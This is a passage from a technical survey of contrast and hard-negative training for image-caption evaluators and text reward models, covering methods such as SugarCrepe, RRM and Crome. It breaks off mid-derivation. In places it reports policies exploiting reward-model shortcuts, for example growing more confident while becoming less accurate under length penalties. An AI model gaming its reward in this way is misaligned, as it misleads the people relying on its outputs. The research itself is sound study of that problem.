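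A false negative does more harm than a wasted example. If an evaluator correctly gives two true captions the same score, it can reduce its loss on the pair only by scoring one lower than the other.

Automatic checks catch some of these errors. Ma and colleagues, who gave the example of the white and furry dog, used the dictionary database WordNet to choose replacements that were either opposites or members of the same broad category, such as "black" or "pink" for "white". For swaps, they also used a language model to test whether one caption implied the other, and filtered out the faulty negatives. Neither check uses the picture, so neither can reveal a dog's breed. Changing "a child" to "a girl" can also leave a caption true, so Hsieh and colleagues examined the pictures.

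Some errors survive in published datasets. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had two experts rank the captions for 100 pictures from a dataset of captions with replaced words. The experts agreed on the right ranking for 97. Kamath and colleagues traced the failures to errors in the data, including supposedly wrong captions that fit the picture.

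### Clues that give the label away

An altered caption, even a false one, is a poor negative if an evaluator can spot it without the picture. Early benchmarks made their negatives with simple rules, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Olives and grapes inside a plate". Hsieh and colleagues tested two text-only models on these benchmarks. One scored captions for plausibility and the other for grammar, and each chose the caption with the higher score.

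On nine of ten benchmark tasks, at least one of the text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. When the wrong captions swapped attributes between objects, the plausibility model was right 82.6% of the time and the best CLIP model 63.4%. So a high score on these tasks was not evidence that a model had compared the caption with the picture.

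SugarCrepe, the replacement benchmark, has 7,512 examples. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent altered captions, then removed false negatives by hand. They measured how much higher or lower each text-only model rated the true caption than the altered one, and discarded examples until the differences in the two directions balanced. Both text-only models then scored about 50%. Hsieh and colleagues left out negated captions because "no" and "not" would always reveal the answer. Their training experiment shows how completely a model can rely on such a clue. After fine-tuning on negated captions, a CLIP model scored 99.5% on negatives of that type, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's captions with added elements, the model trained on negated captions scored 85.8% and the ordinary one scored 85.6%.

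Altered captions can be fluent and still differ from the originals in how often they use certain words, which no single caption shows. Li and colleagues found that GPT often replaced "giraffe" with "elephant" when it altered captions from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. COCO's own captions mention giraffes more often than elephants, so "elephant" became a sign of an altered caption. The checks used for SugarCrepe would not detect this, because both words are plausible and grammatical.

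To remove textual clues that a caption had been altered, Li and colleagues divided their training captions into five parts. They trained a text-only classifier on four parts, used it to guess which captions in the fifth were altered, and repeated this for each part. Of the captions the classifier guessed correctly, they discarded the 30% on which it was most confident. A text-only model could identify altered captions 75.9% of the time before filtering and 56.4% afterwards. The same test on SugarCrepe gave 69.0%.

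The filtering also improved the evaluator trained on the data. On MagicBrush, a benchmark of pictures before and after an edit, the starting model scored 82.6%. Training on unfiltered captions raised the score to only 83.0%, while training on filtered captions raised it to 87.3%. A random subset as small as the filtered one gave 83.1%, so the benefit did not come from having less data. The gain from filtering was often smaller on other benchmarks, such as 0.5 points on Winoground's strictest score. Most results were best when filtering removed 30% to 40% of the captions, and removing more left too little to learn from.

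A dataset that passes one filter can still contain clues to the right answer. Udandarao and colleagues trained a captioning model on pictures and text, then tested it on SugarCrepe without the pictures. It scored 82.4%, while a standard CLIP model with the pictures scored 72.9%. Much of this result came from captions with added elements, where the captioning model was right about 98% of the time. Adding words makes a caption longer and usually lowers its total probability under a language model, so choosing the more probable caption works well. When the altered captions replaced one object with another, CLIP did much better, scoring 90.9% to the captioning model's 71.6%.

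Text benchmarks have similar flaws. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that in RewardBench's math items, the right solution always gives its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing true and altered examples from the same source and testing several captions against several pictures at once. Winoground uses this second method in 400 hand-made items, each with two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A model passes an item if it scores both right pairings above both wrong ones. Random scores pass one time in six. A model whose score is only $f + g$, with one term for the picture and one for the caption, can never pass, because the two right pairings and the two wrong ones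 have the same total score.

Crossing the pairs in this way still leaves one kind of clue. Suppose people made the original caption and photograph, and machines made the altered caption and its picture. An evaluator could get every pairing right by matching human text with human photographs and machine text with machine pictures, without counting the apples. This clue depends on both the caption and the picture, so it is part of $h$ and does not cancel. Using the same generator for both pictures and the same writer for both captions would remove it.

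Even clean negatives may teach the wrong lesson if the evaluator cannot detect the fact that changed. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) trained only the text half of an image–text model and kept its picture half fixed. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the model ranked a correct caption first for 52.1% of pictures when trained without hard negatives, but for only 25.0% when trained with one per picture. The researchers suspect that the text half learned superficial differences in wording that the fixed picture half could not support. False negatives may also have contributed, because a second model checked the longer descriptions but not the hard negatives. The drop was smaller when training used two correct captions per picture, with a hard negative reducing the figure from 54.5% to 50.8%.

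### Rewordings that keep the meaning

If every altered caption in training is wrong, an evaluator can do well by detecting alterations, without learning which ones matter. Kamath and colleagues tested for this with what they call hard positives, small changes that keep a caption true. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. Changing the word order can also keep a caption true. "The crouched cat and the open door" means the same as "the open door and the crouched cat", but "the open cat and the crouched door" does not.

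They added 56,191 hard positives to existing benchmarks, giving each picture two true captions, $c$ and $c_p$, and one false caption, $c_n$. The usual test requires only $s(c) > s(c_n)$, where $s$ is the evaluator's score for the picture and caption. The stricter test also requires $s(c_p) > s(c_n)$. Brittleness is how often the false caption scores between the two true ones. The table gives the results for replaced words.

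| Model | Usual test | Stricter test | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| SVLC, trained on hard negatives | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM, trained on hard negatives and new descriptions | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
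| Random scores | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only about 2 on the stricter one. Part of each model's drop is expected, because even random scores do worse on the stricter test, but DAC-LLM dropped 38.7 points and CLIP 14.9. DAC-LLM dropped more because it lowered its score slightly more for a harmless change than for a harmful one. On average, it gave true captions 0.160, false ones 0.134 and harmless rewordings 0.131. The drops were smaller for word swaps, averaging 12.5 points with hard-negative training, compared with 10.9 for CLIP.

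A general penalty for altered wording is part of $f$, so it could make a reward model appear better at rejecting false captions without helping it choose between a policy's outputs.

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one harmless rewording for each of 591,753 COCO captions, then trained on the rewordings, the original captions and an equal number of hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy on the stricter test from 55.7% to 58.0% and reduced brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9%, but lowered the score on the usual test by 4.9 points. Training without any hard negatives gave only 49.8% on the stricter test, because the model learned that changes never matter.

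The rewordings have to resemble the alterations. A model trained only on swaps, both harmful and harmless, scored 51.6% on the stricter test for replaced words, while one trained only on replacements scored 59.0%. Adding looser paraphrases to SVLC's training left its score on replaced words almost unchanged, at 45.0%, and lowered its score on swaps from 61.6% to 45.4%.

Text reward models are also sensitive to harmless changes. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. Each was meant to preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the two responses. All the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than chance on the more adversarial changes.

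They then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss was

$$\big(R(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The second term alone would be satisfied by a model that gave everything the same score, so the first term has to keep the scores informative. The table gives accuracy before and after the transformations.

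| RewardBench category | Standard model | Model trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The paraphrase-trained model lost less accuracy than the standard model in every category, even though most of the transformations were of kinds it had not seen in training. But it started with lower accuracy, and on safety it was still behind the standard model after the transformations. When the researchers used each reward model to select outputs or fine-tuning data, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of cases.

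These results concern paraphrased responses. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts during training, but this worked less well in early experiments. The method therefore offers little evidence on how to make a reward model ignore harmless changes to the instruction while still noticing harmful ones.

### How things stand in 2026

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues published a more controlled test in September 2026, in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. They used 5,000 annotated pictures to build captions with up to 12 elements, each an object, an attribute or a relation. Every altered caption replaces one element with another of the same type. They tested seven models, including two trained on hard negatives, NegCLIP and CE-CLIP.

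One experiment tested whether seven models could tell each true caption from four versions in which only attributes were changed. For all seven, each additional attribute in the caption lowered the success rate by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, while additional objects made little difference or helped. An evaluator that detects a wrong colour in "a red apple" may therefore miss the same error in a caption that lists six colours.

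Another experiment compared whole captions with the same captions split into single facts. For captions made of objects and attributes, SigLIP 2, a recent model without special training on hard negatives, did 12.7 points better on the split version. CE-CLIP did 20.3 points better on the whole captions, which Gandhi and colleagues take as a sign that its training improved joint reasoning. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because a split caption counts as correct only if every separate answer is right. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of 12 independent facts would get all of them right only 28% of the time.

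The study's safeguards against unfair negatives are weaker than SugarCrepe's because the dataset was too large for people to check. To limit false negatives, the researchers rejected any replacement that already appeared in the picture's annotations, but annotations are rarely complete. To look for clues in the text, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how predictable the captions were. Predictability differed negligibly between the true captions and the closest altered ones for objects and attributes, and slightly for relations. A different text-only model might still find clues, as happened with SugarCrepe. The researchers also say this check is uninformative for the short, single-fact captions.

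The study's altered captions are all meant to be false, so it does not test whether models overreact to harmless changes. Kamath and colleagues had tested NegCLIP for this in 2024. It was more brittle than the original CLIP on swaps (26.4% compared with 21.7%) but less brittle on replaced words (21.5% compared with 23.2%).

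## Unrelated instructions as contrasts in text reward models

The easiest way to mismatch a prompt and response is to put a response from one record in a preference dataset under another record's prompt. This requires no writing or editing, and the response will rarely answer the new prompt.

RRM and Crome both use unrelated instructions as contrasts. They make reward models less dependent on general features of a response, such as its length, and improve accuracy on difficult comparisons. But a model can get all of these contrasts right by recognising the topic, without checking whether a response has the right number, colour or format.

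### How RRM builds its training set

Liu and colleagues developed RRM ("robust reward model") because, they argue, one cannot always tell from ordinary preference data whether an artefact such as length affects the labels. They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each record two random partners and a pool of six responses. These responses form 15 pairs under the record's own prompt, 14 of them new.

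Suppose the record is the question about subtractive primary colours, with "cyan, magenta and yellow" chosen and "red, green and blue" rejected. Its partners are questions about renewing a passport and about tides, each with two responses.

| Pair, under the question about subtractive colours | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two colour answers | 1 | The original preference |
| A colour answer and a passport or tide answer | 8 | The colour answer wins |
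| Two answers from the passport and tide records | 6 | Tie |

The second rule also covers rejected responses, so "red, green and blue" ranks above a good passport answer. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be worth training on, so Liu and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model on the original data and run it on a random half of the new pairs. They keep a pair only if the model's predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2. A pair in which the on-topic response should win therefore stays if the model gave that response a probability of 0.8 or less. A tie stays if the model gave either response 0.7 or more. The original data had about 700,000 pairs and the final training set had 2.4 million, so roughly a third of the pairs that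 the model checked passed the filter.

The shuffling has a useful mathematical consequence. Before filtering, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. A scalar model that ignores the prompt gives each response a single score $g(y)$, so its leads over all the on-topic and off-topic pairs cancel:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[g(y_{\text{on-topic}}) - g(y_{\text{off-topic}})\big] = 0$$

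The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so a lead for the wrong response raises the loss more than an equally large lead for the right response lowers it. If the leads average zero, the average loss cannot fall below 0.69, the loss from scoring every response equally. A model that ignores the prompt therefore cannot get below 0.69 on these pairs by favoring longer or more polished responses.

The filter upsets this balance, probably helpfully. If the first model favours long responses, many of its mistakes will be pairs in which a long off-topic response scored too high relative to a short on-topic one, and the filter keeps those pairs. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs in the original data, whereas chosen responses in the RRM data were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

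Ties penalise general preferences directly. For a scalar model with a difference of $\Delta$ between the two scores, the tie loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 points in either direction. Liu and colleagues used a pairwise model in their own experiments, so they represented a tie as a target probability of 0.5.

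### What RRM changed

Liu and colleagues trained standard and RRM versions of the nine-billion-parameter and two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | 9B: standard → RRM | 2B: standard → RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% → 96.5% | 96.5% → 97.2% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% → 65.6% | 42.5% → 49.0% |
| Safety | 78.5% → 83.9% | 72.7% → 72.7% |
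| Reasoning | 94.6% → 90.6% | 72.3% → 70.1% |
| Average | 80.6% → 84.2% | 71.0% → 72.3% |

Most of the improvement is in difficult chat, where the standard 9B model was close to chance. Reasoning got worse at both sizes.

The effect on selection was larger. Liu and colleagues used the 9B reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 40.5% with the standard model and 62.8% with RRM, whose selections were 41% shorter. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15.1 points with RRM and 3.7 points with the standard model.

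Without adjustment for length, the win rate rose only from 57.6% to 63.0%, so most of the 22-point gain depends on the length correction. That correction is reasonable in principle, since a judge biased toward long answers will undervalue short ones, but it is imperfect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

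In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained both kinds of reward model. They sampled responses from a policy, added the same opening to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and counted how often the best-of-N winner had it. A reward model unaffected by the phrase would select it about as often as it occurred. RRM selected it less often than the standard model did. A similar test with an emoji gave the same result after training on data with both planted bold text and planted emojis.

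These tests are good evidence that the method can remove a shortcut that nobody has specified in advance. But Liu and colleagues planted the features at random, regardless of the prompt, and shuffling is best suited to removing shortcuts of that kind. A feature such as bullet points would be harder to remove, because it might be common in good answers to some kinds of question and rare in others.

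### Ties and length correction

The ties implement RRM's causal argument more directly than any other part of the method, but they contributed little. To compare several reward models, Liu and colleagues used each one to pick the best and worst of five responses per prompt. They then trained a policy on each model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without a reinforcement learning loop. MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations, scored out of 10.

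| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |

Removing the ties lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.8 points and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. The balance in the on-topic and off-topic pairs may already make length useless as a predictor, which would leave less for the ties to correct.

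ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for length alone. It gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to correlate with length and the other not to, and then discards the first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate by 14.8 points, compared with 19.0 for RRM, and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. Much of RRM's improvement on these scores could therefore have come from correcting for length. The best evidence that RRM did more is the ordinary win rate, on which RRM scored above the standard model and ODIN scored below it. However, ODIN's responses were also the shortest, which may have led the judge to rate them lower.

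ODIN has been an unreliable baseline. Lamparth and colleagues report that two other groups tried to reproduce it and that neither improved on an uncorrected reward model. In one case, the policy also ended up worse than before training, so the reproduction itself may have failed. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that ODIN mainly shifted selection towards medium-length responses and did little to favour short ones.

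Shorter outputs don't show that a policy has stopped exploiting its reward model, either. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with increasing penalties on length. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

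RRM might avoid this problem because it targets every prompt-independent feature at once, but length is the only such feature that Liu and colleagues measured in the trained policies. For that reason, Lamparth and colleagues' review of 30 published methods for reducing reward-model bias lists RRM among those that improved policies without enough evidence that the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

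### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by a second team led from Google DeepMind, keeps the ties but replaces the on-topic and off-topic pairs. The team argues that comparing a relevant answer with an irrelevant one teaches only a basic notion of relevance. Their method, Crome, instead compares answers to the same question that differ in one quality.

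It has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and its two answers and lists five qualities that matter, such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. The same model rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality at a time, and rewrites the chosen answer to worsen one quality at a time. The better version is labelled the winner.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, go under an unrelated question with the label "tie".
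4. A reward model trained on the original data checks the new pairs, and the same 0.2 threshold as in RRM decides which to keep.

In one example, the task is to give two possible causes of global warming in a table. The original answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat. The less accurate version says they make the sky brighter, the worse-formatted version has no table, and the less concise version adds padding.

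A rewrite may leave recognisable traces, but these do not reveal the label, because the rewritten answer wins if it is an improvement and loses otherwise. A bigger problem is that rewriting one quality often changes other features, so a clearer answer may also be longer. The ties are meant to address this: if the clearer, longer answer wins under its own question but ties under an unrelated one, the model should learn not to reward length for its own sake.

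The two labels also push a model to use the question. If a model ignores the question and gives the better answer the same lead, $m$, under both questions, its average loss over the two records is at least 0.56. It reaches that minimum when $\sigma(m) = 0.75$, a lead of about 1.1 points. A model that distinguishes the questions can give the better answer a large lead under the right question and no lead under the other, which lowers the average loss towards 0.35.

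Srivastava and colleagues trained standard, RRM and Crome versions of several models on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs, with the pairwise model first and the scalar Bradley–Terry model second. The reWordBench figures come from the team's own reconstruction of that benchmark.

| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
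|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6%, 74.6% | 75.2%, 74.8% | 74.0%, 74.0% |
| RewardBench average | 81.2%, 79.1% | 82.5%, 83.5% | 87.8%, 85.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6%, 58.9% | 71.1%, 69.2% | 72.3%, 65.8% |
| Safety | 77.5%, 69.3% | 74.7%, 73.1% | 87.1%, 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9%, 91.2% | 87.3%, 94.4% | 94.4%, 95.7% |
| reWordBench | 60.0%, 61.5% | 64.7%, 65.7% | 72.7%, 69.8% |

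Ordinary validation is of little use here because the three methods score within about a point of each other on new pairs from the training distribution (first row), but differ by much more elsewhere.

The results also provide a new test of RRM, which improved difficult chat by 7 to 13 points in all six comparisons, across three language models and both designs. Reasoning, which had declined in the earlier results, improved in five of the six. The gain in difficult chat is therefore the best-supported of RRM's benchmark effects.

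Crome had a higher RewardBench average than RRM in all six comparisons, but its advantage was mainly in safety and reasoning. RRM did better on difficult chat in three of the six, which suggests that contrasts between relevant and irrelevant answers are more than a crude version of Crome's.

Part of Crome's advantage also depends on the model that writes the new answers. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B, the pairwise model's lead over RRM fell by more than half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on a strong model's knowledge, which seems fair.

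### Crome under selection

Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose among responses to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With 32 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice beat the standard model's in 44.8% of comparisons and lost in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. Against RRM's choice, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. The near-identical margins suggest that RRM's choices were no better than the standard model's on this test. But the comparison is indirect, and if GPT-4 favoured long answers, that could have hidden an advantage for RRM.

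Crome also selected more correct solutions to GSM8K's word problems and fewer harmful responses on WildGuardTest, which includes prompts designed to elicit them. The safety results are less encouraging than the comparison between methods implies:

| Candidates per prompt | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

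These are the rates at which harmful prompts succeeded, and they rose with the number of candidates for every reward model. A reward model that reliably preferred safe responses would have lowered them as candidates were added, because a larger set is more likely to include a refusal. The rates rose more slowly with Crome.

A later version of Crome included policy training. According to Lamparth and colleagues, three rounds of DPO with Crome gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for a policy trained with the standard reward model. Responses were only 4% shorter on average, whereas RRM had cut length by 29% in its own DPO experiment, so Crome's gain is harder to attribute to length. However, the result comes from a single policy model and has no reported margin of error.

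### What the ties contribute to Crome

To separate the two kinds of pair, Srivastava and colleagues trained one version of Crome on the original data and the rewritten answers alone. They compared it with versions that added different kinds of tie:

- Two answers under an unrelated question, as in standard Crome.
- An answer and its paraphrase, under the right question.
- The chosen answer and a rewrite of the rejected answer that matches its quality but keeps its style, also under the right question.
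- A mixture of the first and third kinds.

Every version with ties did better on average than the version without them. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average, while ties between answers of matched quality gave the best reWordBench result.

In RRM, by contrast, removing the ties made almost no difference. RRM without ties still had its on-topic and off-topic pairs, which place responses under the wrong prompt and make general features useless as predictors. Crome without ties had no mismatched questions, so a model could learn to recognise the better rewrite from the answers alone. The two results are consistent if a reward model needs some mismatched pairings but does not need them in both forms.

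All the versions in the Crome comparison include the rewritten answers, so it does not show how much ties could achieve without them.

RRM and Crome also build their ties differently. In RRM, four of the six ties combine answers from two different records, so one answer may happen to be closer to the prompt than the other. Crome uses two answers to the same question, so both are about equally far from the unrelated question, and the remaining differences are in quality and style.

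### Are two off-topic answers equally good?

The tie label is based on the assumption that there is no reason to prefer either answer if neither fits the question. But suppose the question is how to renew a passport, and one answer politely refuses to help with a weapon while the other gives instructions for building one. Neither helps with the passport, but most developers would want a reward model to score the refusal higher, and the tie label penalises the model for doing so.

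RRM's second rule can produce a worse case. If someone asks for the weapon instructions, the rejected response that supplies them is on topic, so it ranks above a harmless answer about passports.

Liu and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest two remedies, but did not test either. They note that safety can matter regardless of the prompt, and suggest removing any new pair whose winner gets a low score from a separate safety model. They also suggest having a language model check the labels against general rules on safety, style and factual accuracy.

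The measured effect on safety is mixed. In the original experiments, RRM raised the RewardBench safety score by 5.4 points for the 9B model and left it unchanged for the 2B model. In Srivastava and colleagues' six comparisons, the score rose four times, stayed level once and fell by 2.8 points once. The scarcity of such pairs may have limited the harm, since only about 4% of the pairs in RRM's mixture came from its one dataset built specifically around safety. A developer with more safety data would have more of these problematic labels.

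The same problem applies to other qualities that do not depend entirely on the question. A worked solution with an arithmetic mistake is flawed whatever the problem was, and labeling it as tied with a correct solution trains the model to ignore the mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of RRM's losses may arise because reasoning and safety can be judged partly without the question. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that reward models can still select good mathematics solutions without the question. But Liu and colleagues did not report RewardBench scores for RRM without ties, so the cause of its losses in reasoning remains uncertain.

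Random pairing also produces some false negatives, since a reply such as "Could you tell me more?" suits many prompts. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), annotators checked 500 randomly borrowed replies to everyday conversations and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, but the researchers had avoided short, generic replies. Specific requests probably produce fewer accidental matches than casual conversation does.

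### Topic matching

Random contrasts may teach a model only to match topics. The same dialogue study tested this on evaluators that judge whether a reply suits a conversation. Besides random replies, its dataset includes unsuitable replies that people wrote to fool such evaluators. The table shows how accurately the study's best evaluator separated suitable replies from each kind of unsuitable reply. Guessing would score 50%.

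| Unsuitable replies in training | Tested on random replies | Tested on replies written to fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Written to fool evaluators | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Training on random replies left the evaluator with a large weakness that was not visible in its score on random replies. Adding 500 harder examples, 1% of those available, raised the share of deceptive replies it caught from 45.6% to 70.9%. However, training only on the harder replies cut the accuracy of another evaluator in the study on random replies from 82.4% to 64.0%.

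People or a language model must write such replies. *Pneg* (2022) used GPT-3 for this and found that the extra data generally helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 10,000 added examples.

These evaluators were small by current standards, and today's reward models start with much better language ability. This strengthens the objection in one respect, because recent reward models trained without swapped prompts already pick out a response's own prompt from random ones about 90% of the time or more. They therefore have little left to learn about topic from random contrasts.

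RRM's consistent improvement on difficult chat plausibly came from weakening general preferences that had been overriding what the models had already learned. In the earlier colours example, a general preference of 3 points for "red, green and blue" outweighed the 2 points by which the model's knowledge favoured the right answer. Contrasts with passports and tides cannot teach the difference between subtractive and additive colours, so they would not help a model that had not already learned it. But if they reduce the general preference from 3 points to 1, a model that has learned the difference will score the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one.

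Even this benefit is not guaranteed. Liu and colleagues argue that training on their added pairs removes the influence of artefacts, but a model could satisfy all the new labels and keep its preference for length. Let $t(x, y)$ be 1 if the response is on topic and 0 if it is not, let $\ell(y)$ be the length of the response, and let the score be

$$R(x, y) = t(x, y)\,\big[10 + \ell(y)\big]$$

Off-topic responses all score zero, and every on-topic response scores higher. Among on-topic responses, the longest still scores highest. Nearly all of a policy's responses are on topic, so this model would reward length in almost all of them.

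Srivastava and colleagues describe something similar when they explain their ties. They write that if a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties train it to do so only when the answer is relevant. A policy could still be rewarded for filling its relevant answers with bullet points.

Trained models do not seem to behave entirely like this formula. In the planted-phrase test, all the candidates answered the prompt, and RRM still chose answers containing the phrase less often than the standard model. Learning to ignore a feature in off-topic answers apparently carries over, at least in part, to on-topic ones. However, the original preference pairs still reward the shortcut, and the borrowed pairs do not counter it among on-topic answers. Countering it there requires training data in which on-topic answers have the favoured feature and still lose.

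## Near-miss instructions in text reward models

Near-misses can teach distinctions that unrelated instructions cannot, such as that between subtractive and additive colours. Training on them has made models much better at recognising which instruction a response belongs to, but has improved the responses themselves less. The clearest improvements have come from training in which the altered instruction reverses the ranking of two responses, rather than only lowering the score of one.

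### Fine-tuning on Contrast Instructions

In 2023, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples that had the same format as their Contrast Instructions benchmark and came from the same four datasets.

| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
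| Fine-tuned on contrasts | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |

The fine-tuned models improved by 10.6 and 13.5 points on the two consistency measures but stayed well below the human scores of over 80%. Their accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose by only one point, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

Shen and colleagues call the consistency gains "unfair", evidently because the models had been trained on the test's format. They designed their two other methods to work without knowledge of that format. ConvexDA replaces words in the two responses with synonyms. It makes five such versions of each training example, maps them as points on a plane according to their meaning, and keeps one from the outer edge in place of the original, so the training set does not grow. RewardFusion, applied when the model is in use, averages the score of a response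 with the scores of very similar training examples.

ConvexDA alone raised response consistency to 56.5% and instruction consistency to 53.7%. It never changes the instruction, so it can make a model less dependent on particular words in a response but adds no new training incentive to take the instruction into account. That may be why its effect was so much smaller.

Shen and colleagues then trained two chatbots by reinforcement learning on Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with the reward model fine-tuned on contrasts. Human raters scored the answers to 500 new questions at 0%, 50% or 100% on each of three qualities.

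| Average rating | Standard reward model | Fine-tuned on contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Only the difference in usefulness was statistically significant, which makes sense. The raters counted an answer as useful if it answered the question directly, and near-miss questions test that. Both chatbots already stayed on topic, so relevance had little room to improve. The wrong answers in the contrasts are mostly good answers to other questions, so they do little to train a reward model to spot false statements.

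GPT-4 also rated the second chatbot's answers higher on MT-Bench's single-turn questions, at 3.89 out of 10 against 3.44 for the first. Both scores are very low by current standards, and the experiment compared only one pair of chatbots, so it is encouraging but limited evidence that near-miss training helps a policy.

### A policy as its own reward model

Near-misses can also train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

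$$R(x, y) = s(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $s(x, y)$ is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was in the frozen reference copy, and negative if training has made it less likely. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)\big)$$

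Both responses belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Like ordinary reward-model training, DPO on ordinary preference data is limited because it never compares the same response under two instructions.

### IOPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, tried to add that comparison. The name stands for input–output preference optimisation. Each training example has two instructions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that differ in some of their constraints, and a response to each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The policy learns to prefer the two right pairings, taken together, to the two wrong ones:

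$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x_1, y_1) + s(x_2, y_2) - s(x_1, y_2) - s(x_2, y_1)\big)$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the crossed difference $\Delta$, computed with the implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as a comparison of responses plus a comparison of instructions. But the same four terms can be grouped either way:

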